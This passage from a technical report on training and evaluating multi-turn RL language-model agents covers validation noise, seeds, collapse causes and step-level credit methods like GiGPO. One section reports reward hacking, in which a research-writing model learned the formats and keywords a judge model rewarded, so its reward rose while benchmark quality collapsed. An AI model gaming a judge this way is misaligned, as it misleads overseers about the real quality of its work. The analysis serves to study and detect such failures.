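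A training success rate can differ from a validation success rate because the validation tasks may be harder or less familiar. The two rates may also define success differently. In Wang's WebShop runs, the training reward was a partial score for how well a purchase matched the request, but validation counted only perfect matches. If a model's imperfect purchases came closer to the request without becoming perfect matches, its training reward would rise but its validation success rate would not.

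Temperature can make an even larger difference. Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, each between two tokens, and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.8. At the training temperature of 1.0, it succeeds 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time. At a temperature of 0.4, the probability of the right token becomes

0.8^2.5 / (0.8^2.5 + 0.2^2.5) ≈ 0.97

and the success rate rises to 74%. The model and the tasks are the same in both cases. Lower temperature favours whichever token the model already prefers, so it hurts when that preference is wrong: a right token with a probability of 0.4 falls to 0.27. At the extreme, Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, use a test temperature of 0 in their repeated runs, which means that the model always writes its most likely token.

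Researchers must also decide which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, to report. Choosing the best point on a noisy curve inflates the result. If a model's true success rate stays at 50%, the best of 30 tests of 32 episodes each will average about 68%. One of Wang's runs peaked at 75.0% but averaged 51.6% over its last six checks, and its final model scored 52.9% on 140 games.

Using the final checkpoint avoids this bias but doesn't show how quickly the model learned. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the average height of the whole validation curve. Their method counts each episode once in the group average, however many steps it has. In two extra WebShop runs, it reached a final success rate of 58.2%, compared with 47.3% for GRPO, but the average height of its curve was slightly lower, at 29.2% compared with 30.3%.

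### When success rises but single steps get worse

Even a rising success rate doesn't show that the model makes better decisions at each step. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested this on DeepCoder-MT, a programming task with up to ten turns. They trained the model on the reward for the whole episode and separately measured the quality of each step as the share of unit tests its code passed. During training, the episode reward rose by 0.331 while average step quality fell by 0.097.

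Even if the trained model reaches harder situations, that does not fully explain the falling average. Zhu and colleagues collected intermediate situations from episodes played before and after training, then sampled 16 actions from each version of the model in every situation. The trained version of Qwen3-4B acted better in only 46.8% of situations on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on Frozen Lake.

When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action just before the test, the trained model chose the better next action in 67.3% of cases on DeepCoder-MT. It went on to solve 38.5% of these episodes, compared with 22.9% for the original model. Much of the gain in success seems to come from recovering from mistakes and persisting.

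This makes the validation result depend on the step limit. The next table shows the chance that at least one of eight attempts solves a DeepCoder-MT task.

| Qwen3-4B on DeepCoder-MT | A quarter of the turn limit | The full turn limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.0% | 48.3% |
| After standard GRPO | 29.2% | 59.0% |
| After GRPO with varied turn limits | 38.1% | 61.2% |

Standard training adds about 11 points at the full limit but subtracts about 5 at a quarter of the limit. Varying the limit from task to task during training avoided this loss, and step quality stayed level or rose slightly.

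A lower score per step is not always a problem. A programmer who tests a rough draft and repairs it may write worse code per attempt and still finish more tasks. Lower scores per step matter more when a mistake can be permanent, such as a bad push in Sokoban or an error in a live database.

### When the reward rises and the benchmarks collapse

The gap can grow much larger when a model scores the training episodes. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained models to search for information and write long answers to research questions. No fixed rule can grade such answers, so each question has a *rubric*, a list of specific requirements. A judge model checks each one, and the reward is the share of requirements the answer meets.

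Training ran in rounds, and the model trained in each round wrote the rubrics for the next. Mei and colleagues deliberately continued training Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, past their usual stopping point. They compared the average training reward with the average score on three separate research benchmarks.

| Round | Average training reward | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
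| 1 | 0.24 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 22.7 |

The reward doubled over the first three rounds while the benchmark score barely moved. In round 4, two of the three benchmark scores fell by 88%. The model still wrote fluent text, but it was off topic. Mei and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the formats and keywords that the judge rewarded, an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task.

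The rise from 0.24 to 0.66 is hard to interpret because the rubrics changed every round, so an answer of the same quality could score higher against easier requirements. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the reward fell instead of rising as benchmark results worsened after round 2. The reward is a poor guide to quality because it can rise or fall while quality declines.

Mei and colleagues propose a warning sign that uses only the training scores. Their rule is to stop training when the share of answers scoring either 0 or at least 0.99 exceeds both 0.15 and twice its value in the previous round. In the larger model, this share rose from 0.054 in round 2 to 0.195 in round 3, one round before the collapse. They report that the rule also worked for the smaller model, but their figures imply a share of only about 0.06 in its third round, below the 0.15 limit, so the rule as written would not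 have stopped that run.

### How much noise a validation point contains

A validation success rate is an estimate from a limited number of episodes. If the true rate is p and the n episodes are independent, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The table uses a true success rate of 50%, where the error is largest. If two methods with the same true rate are each tested on n episodes, their measured rates will differ by more than the value in the last column only 5% of the time.

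| Test episodes | Standard error | 95% range | Gap needed between two methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.8 points | ±17 points | 25 points |
| 140 | 4.2 points | ±8 points | 12 points |
| 256 | 3.1 points | ±6 points | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3 points | 4 points |

If two methods have validation success rates of 55% and 45%, a single check on 32 episodes is not enough to tell which is better, and even 140 episodes would leave doubt. Establishing a five-point gap, which papers often present as an improvement, takes about 770 episodes per method.

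A gap that persists over several checks is stronger evidence. Averaging six checks of 32 episodes gives 192 episodes and a standard error of about 3.6 points if the errors are independent. They may not be if every check uses the same games. Suppose a model always solves half of all games and never solves the rest. If 20 of the 32 test games happen to be ones it can solve, the curve will be flat at 62.5%, which is 12.5 points too high. Testing two methods on the same games still makes the comparison fairer, because neither gets an easier set.

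A result of 0% is also uncertain. A model that still solves 5% of games would score 0% on about one in five 32-episode checks. If the checks were independent, it would score 0% on five in a row only about one time in 3,600. A collapse rule that requires five low checks in a row is therefore much less likely to raise a false alarm than one that triggers on the first.

### The same models on 140 games

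Wang shows how much these choices can matter. Wang tested each ALFWorld model on 32 episodes every five training steps and averaged the last six results. Wang then tested the final models again on 140 games in rooms that appear in training and on the 134 games in new rooms. The program ran six of those 134 games twice to fill the last batch.

| Method | Last six checks during training | 140 games, familiar rooms | New rooms |
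|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, 8 billion parameters | 32.8% | 45.0% | 39.3% |
| Standard GRPO, 4 billion parameters | 49.5% | 42.9% | 42.1% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, 4 billion parameters | 52.6% | 57.9% | 44.3% |

The training checks suggested that the 8-billion-parameter model was much worse than the smaller one, but on 140 games it was slightly better. Wang attributes most of this change to the small number of validation games. However, the 32.8% success rate from the training checks already averages 192 episodes, so sampling error alone would produce a 12-point shift only about once in 40 comparisons. That rate also averages six versions of the model from the last 25 steps, whereas the 140-game test used only the final version, which may have been better.

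GRPO without the division led standard GRPO by 15.0 points in the second test, up from 3.1. Their 95% ranges, 49.6% to 65.8% and 35.0% to 51.2%, overlap slightly, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. Sampling error alone would produce a 15-point gap in about one of 90 comparisons. However, Wang compared many methods, so an occasional large gap is likely. In new rooms, the lead was only 2.2 points. These results are good evidence that removing the division did no harm, and much weaker evidence that it gave a 15-point benefit.

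Wang makes firm claims only about gaps of at least 25 points where the ranges do not overlap. This strict rule suits a study that reports 29 test results, because a 5% threshold applied to 20 comparisons of equally good methods would produce one false difference on average.

### Different seeds produce different models

More test episodes give a better measurement of one trained model, but they do not show how a second training run would turn out, because that run would have a different seed, different episodes and different updates.

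Researchers knew about this problem long before they trained language-model agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

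Recent agent papers commonly use one to three seeds because each run takes a lot of compute. Each of Wang's 150-step runs took 18 to 24 hours, and the larger models ran on eight GPUs. Wang used one seed for most of the study's 74 runs and three for the main comparisons. Zhang and colleagues used one seed for their main results and added two more in two settings. Chen and colleagues counted collapses over ten runs, which is unusually many.

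Results can vary little across training seeds. Yu and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds. It solved 47.9% of test tasks on average when rewarded only for the outcome, and 68.7% when they added their step rewards. The single runs in their main comparison gave 48.0% and 69.2%, so repeating the training hardly changed the result. The 21-point gap between the two reward schemes is much larger than this variation.

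However, all three seeds started from the same fine-tuned model, so the spread between them leaves out any variation from fine-tuning. The 250 test episodes also cover only 25 tasks, with ten attempts at each. If the model always solves some tasks and always fails the others, the standard error for a new set of similar tasks is closer to 10 points than to the 3.2 that 250 independent episodes would give.

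A small spread between runs can also be luck. In the two extra WebShop runs by Zhang and colleagues, standard GRPO finished at 47.7% and 46.9%, which is consistent with a difference of one success in 128 episodes (61 and 60). The standard deviation of these two runs is only 0.6 points, but the single run in the main results reached 65.6% with the same model size. Zhang and colleagues report the two sets of runs separately, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. The 18-point gap between baseline runs is larger than the improvement from their method in either set.

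The spread between runs can also come mostly from the test. Wang's three runs of standard GRPO with the 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.9%, 40.7% and 48.6% on 140 games. Their standard deviation is 4.1 points, about what chance would produce on a test of that size if all three models were equally good.

### Averages hide collapsed runs

When some training runs collapse, the mean can be far from the result of every run. One of Wang's methods, an extra training loss on an 8-billion-parameter model, ended at 0%, 72.4% and 0% with three seeds. The mean is 24.1% and the standard deviation is 41.8 points. A researcher who ran only one seed would have reported either total failure or one of the best results in the study.

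Two methods with the same mean can also differ in how much their runs vary. One might reach 50% in all three runs, while the other reaches 75% in two and collapses to 0% in the third. The second is better for someone who can train several models and keep the best, but the first is better for someone who can train only once.

Three seeds may also miss collapse. If a method collapses in one run out of five, three runs will show no collapse about half the time.

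Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, warned that comparisons of average scores from a few runs can be unreliable. They recommended reporting ranges of uncertainty and the *interquartile mean*, which averages the middle half of the results. The interquartile mean gives a steadier estimate of typical performance, but it is the wrong summary for stability because it leaves out both collapsed runs if two out of ten collapse. The *performance profile*, which they also recommended, is better for judging stability. It plots the share of runs that score above each possible level, so if two runs in ten collapsed, the curve would start at 80%.

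Some agent papers now report more than a mean. Wang gives a 95% range for each result on 140 games and lists all the runs in the study, including the collapsed ones. Zhang and colleagues report the result for each added seed and show unsmoothed curves. They also say that they left out runs affected by bugs, some further ALFWorld runs and all runs with a 7-billion-parameter model. Disclosing this is good practice, but readers cannot tell whether the missing runs would have changed the conclusions.

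### What to report about a run

A careful report of a training run contains:

- **The parts of the reward.** Separate curves show the training success rate, the penalties and any added rewards. If a model or a changing rubric sets the reward, the report also gives scores from a fixed outside test.
- **The test conditions.** These include the number of episodes, the temperature, the step limit and whether every check uses the same tasks. Results at a shorter step limit and on unfamiliar tasks show how far an improvement extends.
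- **The checkpoint rule.** The researchers choose it before training, for example the final model or the average of the last six checks. If they choose the best checkpoint, they test it again on tasks that played no part in the choice.
- **The uncertainty.** The report separates the sampling error of the test from the variation between training seeds, and it states which earlier stages the seeds share.
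- **Every run.** Unsmoothed curves for each seed appear beside the average, with a reason for each run that the researchers left out.
- **The number of collapses.** The report states the definition of collapse, the number of runs and how long each one lasted. "No collapse in three runs of 150 steps" is much more informative than "stable".

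## Other causes that produce the same falling curve

In a run with a sparse reward, the curve can fall for reasons other than the sparse reward. *Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), lists the symptoms that appear when reinforcement learning moves from single replies to many turns: a gradual or abrupt drop in reward, invalid replies, collapsing entropy and exploding gradients. Out-of-date training data, two programs that compute different results for the same model, and mistakes in building a batch can each produce some of these symptoms.

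To identify one of these causes, researchers keep the task and the reward fixed and change only the suspected fault. Most have done this on maths problems that the model answers in one reply. These experiments show that a run can collapse without a long sequence of actions, but their numbers may not apply to agents.

### Episodes from an outdated copy of the model

In the training loop described at the start, the current model plays every batch, so machines sit idle until the longest episode finishes. *Asynchronous* training removes this wait by having some machines generate episodes continuously while others update the model. The generating machines receive new parameters only at intervals, so their episodes come from an older version of the model, and the resulting update may no longer suit the current one.

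In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured when this delay leads to collapse. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems, using standard GRPO with groups of eight and a reward of 1 or 0. They varied only S, the number of updates between copies, and the learning rate η, which controls the size of each update. The table shows how many updates passed before each run collapsed. Both models gave the same results.

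| Updates between copies (S) | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the interval S multiplied by the learning rate η. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run with 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed, so doubling the interval roughly halves the largest safe learning rate. The timing of a collapse depended only on the learning rate. In all nine runs that collapsed, η multiplied by the number of updates before the collapse was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A run with a low learning rate can therefore improve for ten times as long as one with a higher rate and still collapse.

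The column for η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ isolates the effect of stale data. The run that copied the parameters every 8 updates was stable, and the run that copied them every 16 collapsed. Both runs used the same model, problems, reward and learning rate, so the reward cannot explain the difference.

Song and colleagues also repeated the runs at S = 32 on the larger model with three seeds. At each of the four learning rates, all three runs collapsed in the same batch. An unlucky batch would affect different seeds at different times, so this points to a systematic cause. But the method locates a collapse only to within 32 updates. At the highest learning rate, the runs collapsed at the first point where a collapse could be detected, so their agreement is unsurprising. The lowest rate is better evidence, because all three runs were still healthy after 288 updates and had collapsed by 320.

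Song and colleagues propose that a steady drift in the model's parameters would explain both patterns. The error caused by old data can grow with each update and resets at each copy, with a limit proportional to S × η. If these errors keep pushing the parameters in the same direction, the model moves at a roughly constant speed and eventually reaches a region where the update rule no longer works. They list direct measurements of the drift as checks still to be made.

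A team that suspects stale data should log the learning rate and how many updates old each batch is. The best test is to copy the parameters more often and change nothing else. Lowering the learning rate is a weaker test because it may only delay the collapse. Song and colleagues also tracked how closely successive gradients pointed in the same direction, but near the stability boundary this measure rose only shortly before the reward fell.

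The limits need to be measured again for each set-up. Qwen3-8B, trained on different maths problems, lasted twice as long as the Llama models at the same learning rates. Agent training has more reason to be asynchronous because episodes vary greatly in length. But it may tolerate little delay, because the ALFWorld runs of Zhang and colleagues use a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and every Llama run in the table collapsed at that rate.

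### Two programs that disagree about the same model

Training can also collapse when the parameters are up to date. Most training systems use one program, such as vLLM, to generate text quickly and another, such as FSDP or Megatron, to calculate gradients. Both use the same parameters but do the arithmetic differently. Because computers round their results, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The two programs therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, a discrepancy called *training-inference mismatch*.

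The difference is usually tiny, but it can change which token is most likely. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After the words "The problem states", the most likely next token was "that" in the generating program, but a colon and a line break in the training program.

Mismatch matters because the update compares each token's new probability with its old one, and there are now two old ones. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ratios:

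update ratio = π / p

mismatch ratio = p / q

For each token, π is the probability the training program computes with the current parameters, and p is the probability it computes with the older parameters that played the episode. The generating program's probability with those older parameters is q. The update ratio, π/p, measures how far training has moved the model. The mismatch ratio, p/q, would be exactly 1 if the two programs agreed. Ordinary clipping limits the update ratio but not the mismatch ratio.

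The zero-mismatch study isolated the effect of mismatch by training Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths problems with vLLM and again with VeXact, a generating program that reproduces the training program's probabilities exactly. It used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so that repeated updates on the same data could not affect the comparison.

| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
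| vLLM, before the decline at step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

With GRPO, a 1.7-billion-parameter model kept its training reward near 0.93 when it used VeXact. When it used vLLM and the training program recalculated the old probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped almost to zero after step 1,665. The task and reward function were the same in both runs, so the mismatch between vLLM's probabilities and the training program's caused the fall. Using vLLM's own probabilities as the old ones avoided the final collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4.

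*Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes growth in the mismatch as one of the main signals for monitoring instability. This growth can be an early sign of collapse, but only if a team measures it correctly. In the GRPO run that recalculated the old probabilities, the usual batch averages of KL divergence stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

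A few tokens may cause the problem, so an average can miss it. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes collapses that often began with one or a few tokens. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the generating program and about 0.01 in the training program, a mismatch ratio of about 0.025. Other tokens in the same reply differed by only about 0.001. The number of replies containing such a token rose along with entropy and the gradient norm, and the reward then declined. It is therefore more useful to log the largest mismatch in each batch and the number of badly mismatched tokens than the mean.

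A growing mismatch can have causes other than the software. Dong and colleagues took a stable training method on Qwen3-30B-A3B and gave tokens with a probability below 0.1 more weight in the update. Even 20% more weight made the mismatch grow, and larger distortions made it grow faster and permanently damaged performance. Random changes in weight that averaged out did not have this effect. A systematic error in how the update weights tokens can therefore enlarge the mismatch, which then distorts the update further. In principle, poor credit assignment could start the same loop.

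The most reliable test for a mismatch between the generating and training programs is to generate episodes with a program that matches the training program and see whether the fall disappears. A check that takes less compute is to calculate the probabilities of the same episodes in both programs before any update. This check doesn't involve the reward, so a credit problem alone would leave the two sets of probabilities equal. Lowering the learning rate can't show whether a mismatch is the cause. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the mismatch changes during training and that well-timed reductions in the learning rate keep it at a safe level, but lower rates also help with stale data.

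These results all come from maths, and the size of the problem depends on the type of model. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and the two programs may pick different ones. Dong and colleagues found that its mismatch grew by 88%, while that of a 7-billion-parameter model without this design grew by 2% over the same number of steps. Most agent experiments also use models without this design, so they may be less affected, although the 1.7-billion-parameter model in the GRPO runs lacked it too and still collapsed. Agents may be more exposed in another way, because unlikely tokens showed the largest mismatches and text from tools can make a model write more of them.

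### Many samples with the same beginning

The way a program cuts episodes into training samples can also cause a collapse. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team trained models to simulate an agent's environment by predicting what a terminal, website or phone would show next, given the episode's history and the agent's latest action. A 13-turn episode can supply 13 training samples, each of which includes all the turns before it, so samples from the same episode share long beginnings. When the team trained on all of them, training collapsed quickly. Using one randomly chosen turn from each episode solved the problem.

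Sparse reward cannot explain the collapse, because the model received a score for every prediction. The team relates the collapse to the Echo Trap, in which the model's replies lose their variety. Too few distinct episodes may have contributed. Training episodes averaged 13.4 turns, so 128 predictions taken from complete episodes would cover only about ten episodes. But the team gives no numbers for the collapse, and its fix changed both the overlap and the variety of episodes, so the exact mechanism is uncertain.

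Agent training often splits episodes into steps and uses each step as a training sample, so samples from the same episode can share text. This overlap is small when each step includes only a short history, as in Feng and colleagues' set-up, and much larger when it includes the full history. Logging the number of different episodes in each batch and the share of text its samples have in common shows how much overlap there is. Training on one step per episode, with the reward unchanged, tests whether the overlap is causing the curve to fall.

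### Long failures that outweigh short successes

Splitting episodes into steps also gives long episodes more influence. Zhang and colleagues compare a success in 14 turns with a failure that ran to the 50-turn limit on the same ALFWorld task. The success contains 1,663 tokens of the model's own text, and the failure contains 6,446. If every step is a separate sample, the failure supplies 78% of the samples and 80% of the tokens.

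This affects the update in two places. If the program averages the group's reward over samples, it counts the failure 50 times and the success 14 times, so the average for this pair is 0.22 instead of 0.5. If the program then averages the update over tokens, the failure also has about four times the weight of the success.

*Outcome-Mass Alignment* corrects both by counting each episode once in the group average and giving each episode the same total weight in the update. Zhang and colleagues also tested each correction alone. The next table shows their ALFWorld results alongside a simple calculation for the pair above. In this calculation, an episode's pull is its weight in the update times the distance of its reward from the average. For simplicity, the weights use the number of steps.

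| Correction | Pull of the success | Pull of the failure | Success rate, 1.5 billion parameters | Success rate, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.17 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Group average only | 0.11 | 0.39 | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| Weight only | 0.39 | 0.11 | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 82.8% | 81.2% |

Correcting only the group average made the results worse. The calculation suggests that this is because the two errors cancel when neither is corrected, so fixing only one lets the long failure dominate the update. A program that already averages rewards correctly but weights the update by tokens would have this problem.

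The full method gained 7 to 9 points in single runs, which is within the noise of one test. Two more seeds with the larger model gave stronger support, with average success rising from 70.3% to 86.3%. On WebShop, where successes and failures have similar lengths, the results were mixed, as the explanation predicts. In the main runs, success rose from 65.6% to 70.3% with the smaller model and fell from 64.8% to 57.0% with the larger one.

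Unequal weighting can also be reasonable. Zhang and colleagues contrast their method with AsyncWebRL, which deliberately gives long failures more weight to teach web agents to finish sooner. Their experiments show that length weighting can lower the final success rate, but not that it causes a collapse.

To detect the problem, a team can log the ratio of the average token count in failed episodes to that in successful ones. In the batches that Zhang and colleagues analysed, this ratio was 0.99 on WebShop and between 1.14 and 8.78 on ALFWorld. If weighting episodes equally improves training while every step of an episode still receives the same advantage, the cause was the balance between episodes rather than how credit was assigned within them.

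### Broken turns and text the model did not write

In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems by writing Python code, reading the output and continuing for up to five turns. Training was smooth with only one turn, but with several turns, performance collapsed and the gradient norm repeatedly spiked.

Another possible cause is the output of the code, which can look unlike the text the model learned from. After reading it, the model becomes less certain and is more likely to write improbable tokens. Those tokens become part of the next input, so the problem grows. In one example, the model's text was normal in the first turn, contained improbable passages in the second and third, and was nonsense by the fourth.

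Improbable tokens produce large gradients for two reasons. The first is that the gradient at each token is proportional to

√(1 − 2P + Σⱼ Pⱼ²)

where P is the probability of the token the model wrote and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The expression is 0.14 if the model wrote the likely token and 1.27 if it wrote the unlikely one, nine times as much. The second is that clipping does not limit the probability ratio from above when the advantage is negative. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, its ratio is 10, and in a failed episode the full ratio enters the update.

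Xue and colleagues found that these episodes often contain a *void turn*, a reply with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. When they left every episode with a void turn out of the update, the gradient norm had almost no spikes, and the model scored 50.5% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 22.1% for a baseline that used no code. Removing episodes with very improbable tokens or very large probability ratios did not stabilise training.

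This evidence separates broken turns from poor credit less cleanly than the VeXact experiment separates mismatch from reward. Going from one turn to five adds unfamiliar text but also lengthens the episode. Removing an episode that ended in nonsense also keeps its sound early turns from receiving a negative advantage, which Xue and colleagues count as a benefit of the method. Logging the share of episodes with a void turn and the probabilities of the model's own tokens, turn by turn, would help tell the two causes apart. If poor credit were the only problem, neither would need to get worse in later turns.

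In ALFWorld, the nearest equivalent of a void turn is a reply with no readable action. Excluding every episode that contains one may be too strict, because the usual penalty for invalid actions is meant to teach the model to avoid them.

A related fault is training on text that the model did not write. The record of an episode mixes the model's replies with text from the environment, so the program needs a *mask*, a list marking which tokens count in the update. If the mask is wrong, a successful egg episode would also train the model to write the environment's text, such as the statement that countertop 2 holds three eggs, and a failed episode would lower the probability of the environment's words. The model often gives these words very low probability already, so they can produce the large gradients described above.

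Masking errors can also occur at other stages, and Verma devotes a chapter to one that silently ruins supervised fine-tuning. But a correct mask does not prevent void turns, because the model still reads the environment's text and its next reply depends on that text. Xue and colleagues had unstable runs even with a correct mask.

A researcher can check a mask without any training by decoding the tokens marked for training in one finished episode and comparing the text with the model's replies. The two should be identical. A program can also log how many tokens the update includes and how many the model generated. Any difference that filtering does not explain points to a masking error.

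### Telling the causes apart

Each test in the table leaves the reward unchanged. The mask check and the comparison of probabilities use the fewest resources because they need only a few saved episodes.

| Cause | Typical curve | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|
| Stale episodes | Rises, then drops abruptly, at about the same point for every seed | Copy the parameters more often at the same learning rate |
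| Training-inference mismatch | Rises, then declines, sometimes in stages | Compare both programs' probabilities for the same episodes, then train with a matching generator |
| Shared beginnings | Collapses quickly | Train on one step from each episode |
| Long failures outweigh successes | Learns more slowly or levels off lower | Count each episode once in the group average and weight all episodes equally |
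| Void turns | Collapses with gradient spikes when the task has several turns | Leave out episodes with void turns |
| Masking error | No typical shape | Turn the tokens marked for training back into text and look for words the model did not write |
| Poor credit for individual steps | Flat, slow or stuck at a low level | Rule out the other causes, then change only how the program divides credit among steps |

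## Benchmark comparisons of group-based advantages and learned critics

More new algorithms address poor credit for individual steps than any other cause in the table above. They keep the single final reward but change how the program computes advantages from it. Some extend GRPO by comparing attempts that pass through the same situation, and others return to PPO and train a critic. Most have published results on ALFWorld and WebShop, but these are hard to compare because differences in set-up can matter as much as the algorithm.

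### Comparing actions taken in the same state

GRPO compares whole episodes. GiGPO, the method of Feng and colleagues, also compares single actions and calculates an advantage for each one. Eight attempts at one task start in the same place and often return to the same pages or rooms, so GiGPO can find comparable actions in the episodes it already has.

1. It calculates an episode advantage, Aᴱ = (R(τᵢ) − mean) / F. In one version F is the group's standard deviation, as in GRPO, and in the other F is 1.
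2. It collects every step, from any of the eight episodes, at which the model faced the same state. An episode that returns to a state contributes a step each time.
3. It gives each step a discounted return, Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, with γ = 0.95. The same final reward is therefore worth less to earlier steps.
4. It calculates a step advantage, Aˢ = (Rₜ − mean) / F, using the mean and, where applicable, the standard deviation of the returns in that state group.
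5. It adds the two: A = Aᴱ + ωAˢ. Feng and colleagues set ω to 1 and did not tune it.

A state that occurs only once has nothing to be compared with, so its step advantage is zero. If no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a WebShop search page, to which this report adds example numbers. In one attempt, the model clicks the second item on the page, sees that it is wrong, goes back and clicks the first item. It then picks an option and buys the item, earning 10. In another attempt, it goes from the same search page to the next page of results and never finds the product. The purchase comes four steps after the wrong click and two steps after the right one, so the returns for those clicks are 10 × 0.95⁴ and 10 × 0.95². For simplicity, the table treats these two attempts as the whole group.

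| Action on the search page | Discounted return | Step advantage | Episode advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click the first item | 9.03 | +0.81 | +1.00 | +1.81 |
| Click the second item | 8.15 | +0.60 | +1.00 | +1.60 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −1.41 | −1.00 | −2.41 |

GRPO would give both clicks an advantage of 1. GiGPO ranks the three actions correctly but still gives the wrong click a large positive advantage. Only the discount separates the two clicks, so they would score the same if γ were 1.

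The step advantage also depends on which other attempts reached the page. Without the second attempt, the state group would contain only the two clicks, and their step advantages would be +1 and −1. Because of the division by the standard deviation, a gap of 0.88 in return gives the same step advantages as a gap of 8.8.

The discount also gives GiGPO information about how quickly attempts finish. When all eight attempts succeed without penalties, GRPO gets no signal from the group, but GiGPO still favours actions that led to a quicker finish. When all eight fail without penalties, every return is zero, so neither method gets a signal.

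### What GiGPO gained

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of success rates across three seeds.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 ± 3.1% | 80.4 ± 2.7% | 51.5 ± 2.9% | 68.7 ± 5.1% |
| RLOO | 69.7 ± 2.5% | 75.5 ± 4.6% | 52.1 ± 6.7% | 65.7 ± 4.0% |
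| GRPO | 72.8 ± 3.6% | 77.6 ± 5.2% | 56.8 ± 3.8% | 66.1 ± 3.7% |
| GiGPO, dividing by the standard deviation | 86.7 ± 1.7% | 90.8 ± 1.3% | 65.0 ± 3.2% | 72.8 ± 3.2% |
| GiGPO, without the division | 86.1 ± 4.7% | 90.2 ± 2.3% | 67.4 ± 4.5% | 75.2 ± 3.8% |

The better GiGPO version for each task beats GRPO by 13.9 and 13.2 points on ALFWorld and by 10.6 and 9.1 on WebShop. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation and the GiGPO version that did best on WebShop does not, so the matching baseline for that version is RLOO, which also omits the division. When each version is compared with its matching baseline, step credit added 6.7 to 13.9 points with the division and 9.5 to 16.4 without it. The gain appears for both model sizes, both tasks and both versions, which is stronger evidence than any single figure in the table.

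The division itself has a small effect that varies by chore. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing it raised success from 67.5% to 76.5% on chores that involve examining an object under a lamp, but lowered it from 79.8% to 71.7% on those that involve cooling something. Standard deviations on single chores reach 8 points, so some of these changes may be noise. Feng and colleagues suggest that the division exaggerates updates from very hard tasks and lopsided groups, which would explain why results on WebShop were better without it.

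They also removed each part of the advantage in turn. Removing the episode advantage substantially lowered success on every task. Removing the step advantage hurt most on WebShop and on harder chores, such as moving two objects. Both drops in success were much larger than the effect of the division.

GiGPO needs no extra episodes and no second model. Grouping the states and calculating the step advantages added 0.54 seconds to each iteration, which otherwise took about 363 seconds. On a version of Sokoban that shows the model images instead of text, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 81.0% of puzzles after GiGPO training, compared with 67.1% after GRPO.

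### How state groups change as the model improves

GiGPO depends on states recurring. On ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of state groups contained only one step at the points in training that Feng and colleagues examined, so most groups had multiple steps to compare.

Early in training, many groups were large because the model was stuck. At iteration 10, 16.2% of groups had between 10 and 49 steps, and 5.6% had 50 or more. Eight episodes of up to 50 steps contain at most 400 steps, so a group of 50 means the model spent at least an eighth of its steps in one state. By iteration 75, these shares had fallen to 12.1% and 3.1%. At iteration 140, with success above 80%, most groups had six to eight steps, about one per episode.

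Feng and colleagues read this as a sign that all eight attempts now follow the same sound plan. It also suggests that the comparison may become less informative as the model improves. If all eight attempts take the same action in a state, their returns can differ only because of what happened later, and the step advantage then rewards or penalises the action for those later events.

### States that look the same but are not

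The egg episode from the start of this report shows another problem with matching states. The game printed exactly the same observation both times the model visited countertop 1. On the first visit the model had no egg and moved on to countertop 2, and on the second it put down the hot egg it was holding.

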